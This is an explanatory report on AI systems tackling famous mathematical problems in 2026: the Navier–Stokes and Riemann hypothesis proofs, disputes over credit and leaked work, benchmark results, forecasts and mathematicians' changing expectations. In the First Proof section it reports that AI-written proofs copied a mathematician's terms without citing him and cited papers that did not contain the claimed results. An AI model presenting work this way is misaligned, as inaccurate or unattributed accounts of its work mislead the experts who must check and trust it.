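The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in finite time. The official formulation allows four answers. Statements A and B say that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, while C and D say that some flow breaks down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. Enormous terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

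Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had introduced this approach years earlier. Tao (2026) explains that they build a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The more slowly varying part of the flow amplifies each correction exponentially until it dominates, just as the next one is added, and the corrections barely disturb the slower part. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 2023 the pair had produced a singularity this way in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Each correction needed only a smooth force, but the forces for infinitely many corrections added up to a rough one, and the remaining step was to keep the total smooth.

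Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took that step for the Euler equations with language models from several companies, including OpenAI. By August 22 they had a proof verified in Lean. They wanted time to make it readable, but word of their progress reached OpenAI, and they released their results on the night of September 7. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that Lean had become a time-stamp for claiming a theorem before explaining it properly.

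OpenAI announced its own proof 12 hours later. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company deployed its agents on August 28, but OpenAI says it started training the model that day and began the effort on September 1. The later date must be right, because the agents finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first one started.

OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work. They had heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, so they tried the new model on all the open ones and on some easier problems, giving different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to produce a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them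 the Euler solution. They also used the company's Codex tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff's role to that of a bumble bee cross-pollinating the groups.

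OpenAI says the ideas its staff passed around came from the agents. This makes the staff look more like managers than co-authors, though deciding to bet on Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler solution took some mathematical judgment.

The dispute over credit is about whether the agents also benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex and asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them. He said OpenAI did not answer that question. He also said he didn't know whether it had used the data and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the work. At first it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day it said it was "impossible"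 for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system.

Comparing the methods doesn't settle whether a leak helped OpenAI. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes resembled the pair's, but its Euler proof was completely different. A leak could explain the resemblance, but so could the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour did lead OpenAI to try these problems. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

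GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean, so the theorem is secure. The written proof is less secure. In a paper that Torres summarizes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, produced a singularity with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the pair computed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, a strategy that experts had expected might work.

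### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge had already used Anthropic's model Fable in July to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps are always reversible. Fortune (2026) reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, involved much more guidance.

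The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a version of it for curves over finite fields, using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, a property called multiplicity. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had them combine two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the right analogue in the full problem. This led them to theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. A long chain of these lifts could take the place of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge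 says is the idea that would most astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So he chose the problem and steered the early search, both contributed to the approach, and Claude did most of the later work. Another company's AI also contributed, because Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6. The timeline ends less than six weeks later.

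Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have done this alone, citing Alpöge's talent, his extensive guidance and the years of human work behind Lean and its library Mathlib. Quanta Magazine agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human expert. Marcus is right that Claude did not do it alone, but this doesn't prove that it couldn't have. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He is unlikely to have supplied the mathematics in those parts, though his early choices may have made them possible.

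An expert also guided the work behind Google DeepMind's number theory results in December. Carlo Pagano of Concordia University directed a team of agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which is about the statistics of objects called class groups.

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 175,187 files and no comments. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called this figure a joke and said the real length was about 60,000 pages, most of which he expects to be unnecessary. AI systems have since written much shorter expositions under the direction of Michael Rubinstein and Jimmie Adriazola. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear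 Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Tao notes that the proof has an advantage over one from a machine alone because readers have a human author to ask.

### Failures, prompts and targets

Companies announce their successes but seldom say how often the same systems failed. The results they do report show that failure is common. DeepMind's agent solved nine problems and did not solve 344 others. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, but describes only the Euler and Navier–Stokes solutions. Its agents produced roughly 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text), about 130 billion of them in solving Navier–Stokes.

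The cost is also unclear. OpenAI put it at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the internal model may cost more or less to run. The companies have disclosed little about the computing power behind most of their other results.

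Most of the prompts remain private too. This matters because a prompt can either contain the decisive hint or only state the problem, and the finished proof may look the same either way. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts for Navier–Stokes, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies and their staff choose to share.

People also picked all of these targets, usually from lists of questions that were already famous. The closest to an exception came in August, when Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it proved a different result about the zeta function that nobody had asked for, and offered to write it up as a paper. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked out what the result meant and how it related to earlier research.

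## What tests and forecasts showed, and how expectations changed

A test fixes the problems in advance and counts every attempt, so it shows the failures that company announcements leave out. But people have often concluded much more from scores on mathematical tests than the tasks justified.

### From olympiad medals to research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof and its partner program scored 28 points, reaching silver-medal standard, but they ran for days, while human contestants had a 4.5-hour limit, according to Live Science. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each reached gold-medal standard with 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. Google's score was officially certified, while former medalists graded OpenAI's, according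 to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, warned against concluding that research would be next. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, he noted that contestants spend about 1.5 hours on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, but allowed that some or all of them might soon disappear.

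The Riemann proof arrived 16 months later. Litt's comparison of hours with years turned out to be the weakest part of his argument, because a machine doesn't need as long as a person. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a public OpenAI model needed about an hour to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about covering every edge of a network exactly twice with loops. By January 2026 Litt had himself moved away from time as a measure, telling Epoch AI that professional mathematicians may take longer than the best students to solve an olympiad problem, and that one can often judge a problem's difficulty only after seeing the proof.

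He was still right that the medal was poor evidence about research ability. Six months after the gold medals, he judged the hardest open problems AI had solved to be about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad problem. The research ability came later, and nobody could have predicted from the medals how soon.

### Problems with a number for an answer

Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, runs a harder test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. The first three tiers have about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. For Tier 4, Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 and asked them for problems that a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by one of the thirty, says the main constraint was that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so, however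 abstract the question. Nobody can guess such a number, and a computer can check it instantly. But a system might get the right answer without being able to prove it, by working out some cases and assuming the pattern holds.

Epoch said that AI might take decades to solve some of the 50 problems in Tier 4. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system of that name solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, in a test where Epoch's staff entered the problems and the system's developers never saw them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

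The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), it revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. It released a corrected Tier 4 in June. Some earlier systems probably lost marks for correct answers, so the rise in scores overstates the improvement a little. Most of the rise must be real, because a nearly perfect solver would have scored well above 5% even with that many errors in the test.

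A saturated test can't separate good models from better ones, and Epoch had already begun to use unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that companies announce successes on different Erdős problems, so nobody knows when models first became able to solve them or which model is best. Its benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and every other model solved none.

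Within about a month, the same model almost completed Tier 4 and failed on 66 of 68 open problems. The gap is partly because Tier 4 questions have known answers. It is also because people had been running AI on the Erdős database for most of a year and had already solved many of the easier problems. The 3% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how an AI would do on a typical open problem.

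### Unpublished problems and expert referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on whole proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the main difficulty as finding problems that were new to the AI but had known answers. The organizers asked mathematicians for results from their own current research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in public. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit and a guarantee that the providers would keep no data. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organizers chose, so the test excluded problems that these models could already solve easily.

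The organizers ran all four systems themselves, so they knew nobody had helped with the solutions. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call public models and organize their work. Academic teams built them, one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to work on them. About thirty experts then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions.

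Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Jiang and colleagues caution that this figure combines the successes of all four systems, so it is not a 70% score for any one of them. ProofCouncil was the strongest, according to Aarhus University, where one of its developers works. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The individual problems are more informative than the total:

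- Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks on a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation. One system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees.
- Larry Guth of MIT had needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a result about maps between four-dimensional boxes. No system made substantial progress on it.
- Richard Schwartz of Brown adapted his own theorem about paper Möbius bands so that nobody could simply quote it. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, but that without it one might need years. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating the earlier proof, and several solutions copied his terms and labels without citing him.

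How long people had needed to solve a problem was again a bad guide to whether AI could solve it. Whether the literature contained a similar proof was a much better one. The referees also found that many solutions gave too little detail on the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. An expert has to read such a proof closely to see that it fails.

The third batch, released in October, accounted for this burden by scoring answers from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score less than no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and three other systems four, three and none. The system that solved three declined to answer five. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches because both the problems and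 the scoring had changed.

Neither FrontierMath nor First Proof tests whether machines can choose problems. A person wrote every question and, except in Epoch's sets of open problems, already knew the answer. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but they say they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Klainerman (2026) argues more broadly in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that standard measures miss judgment and imagination. That may be so, but the absence of a test is not evidence that machines can't do these things.

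### A five-year bet, conceded early

Litt had backed his doubts with a bet in March 2025 against Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, the best models could write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. The AI had to do the research without detailed guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. It also had to be able to repeat the feat, though Litt said that one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would probably be enough. Litt would be the judge.

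Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt offered three times as much, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. At those odds, Litt would break even on average if Besiroglu had a 25% chance of winning.

In his January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that 25% now felt a little low. But he predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize problems autonomously in the next ten years. He hadn't yet seen a model make an interesting new definition, discover a new phenomenon or build a theory, and he said these would change his mind.

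In February, Daniel Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet, in a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* excerpts. He thought he had misjudged even existing models, and he doubted that any part of mathematical research was inherently beyond them. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices, a small fraction of what the bet allowed for one paper.

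Litt conceded the bet to Besiroglu although the *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper. He told Be Giant that he did so because he expected the models to meet the terms very soon. He had misjudged how fast the models would improve. He had also assumed that a machine good enough to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were producing excellent work in what he called "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics, where their superhuman knowledge made up for the skills they lacked.

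This explains how he could lose the bet but keep most of his view of what the models can't do. In September, he still named intuition, theory building and finding the right questions as the models' weaknesses (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*). His ten-year prediction about the Millennium Prize problems failed after eight months, when OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof alone would not have met the terms of the bet, because Levent Alpöge had guided it.

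### Dates for the Riemann hypothesis

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who worked on AI for mathematics at Google, expected much faster progress. In 2020, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, he extrapolated that machines would match human mathematicians in 2030. In 2022 he moved the date up to 2026, The New York Times reported the following year in *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*. The revised date was about right for solving stated problems.

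Few people believed Szegedy's early warning at the time. In July, Kevin Buzzard looked back on it in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) and said that AI still could not write a 150-page proof. Four months later, Alpöge released one that was many times longer.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's estimates, also put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too late. In July 2026 the expected date was reportedly still in the 2040s. Four months later, a week before the proof, it had moved up to 2035, still nine years too late, according to a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

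They had strong evidence by then. In October OpenAI had announced a proof that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the line where the Riemann hypothesis puts them. Aaronson writes that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. At dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

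Failed attempts had also misled people about what AI would soon be able to do. Alberto reports that when OpenAI published its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Alberto took these to include Millennium Prize problems. The next month, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem with a newer model.

### What working mathematicians came to expect

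Mathematicians changed their expectations later than Szegedy did, but faster. In 2022 Timothy Gowers could reasonably hope that programs imitating human reasoning would do better than large searches. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora presented his ideas about superhuman AI mathematicians. In *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, Harris (2025) calls him a believer. According to a 2026 feature in Nature, the belief in a "fundamental obstruction" to AI research in mathematics faded within a year. At that point the models' proofs were still three or four pages long at most, and Litt was puzzled that systems with so much knowledge weren't already making big discoveries.

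None of the people Quanta Magazine interviewed for its April 2026 report on AI in mathematics thought AI would replace mathematicians. In July, Jacob Tsimerman said he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years, as cited in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Both views could be true, because people might keep working in a field where machines are better. In a September guest post on Tao's blog, Po-Shen Loh argued that somebody has to steer the machines toward human ends, and that only people who do research will keep the skills to do so.

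Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. Most of them lacked the job security of established professors. When asked whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said it had fallen.

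The sample was not random. The organizers, all at MIT, asked colleagues elsewhere to forward an online form to their departments, and it also spread through group chats. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and most were in the United States. People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The response rate is unknown because there is no list of everyone who received the form. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check, not a rigorous scientific study. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI's mass release of October 6, and all of them before the Riemann proof, so opinion may well have shifted again.

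The question also records only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. It does not mention AI, although the rest of the survey makes the connection obvious.

The written comments show that the figure also depends on how universities and mathematicians respond to AI, so it can't measure what AI is able to do. One respondent feared that administrators would choose $2,000 of AI use over a $40,000 postdoc even if the AI wasn't as good. Another said they could compete using AI but didn't enjoy that kind of mathematics and might prefer to leave. A third found it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would grow, because somebody has to keep up with the machines. Even if AI stopped improving, universities could cut these jobs because they believe it can do the work, and young mathematicians could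 leave because they expect the cuts.
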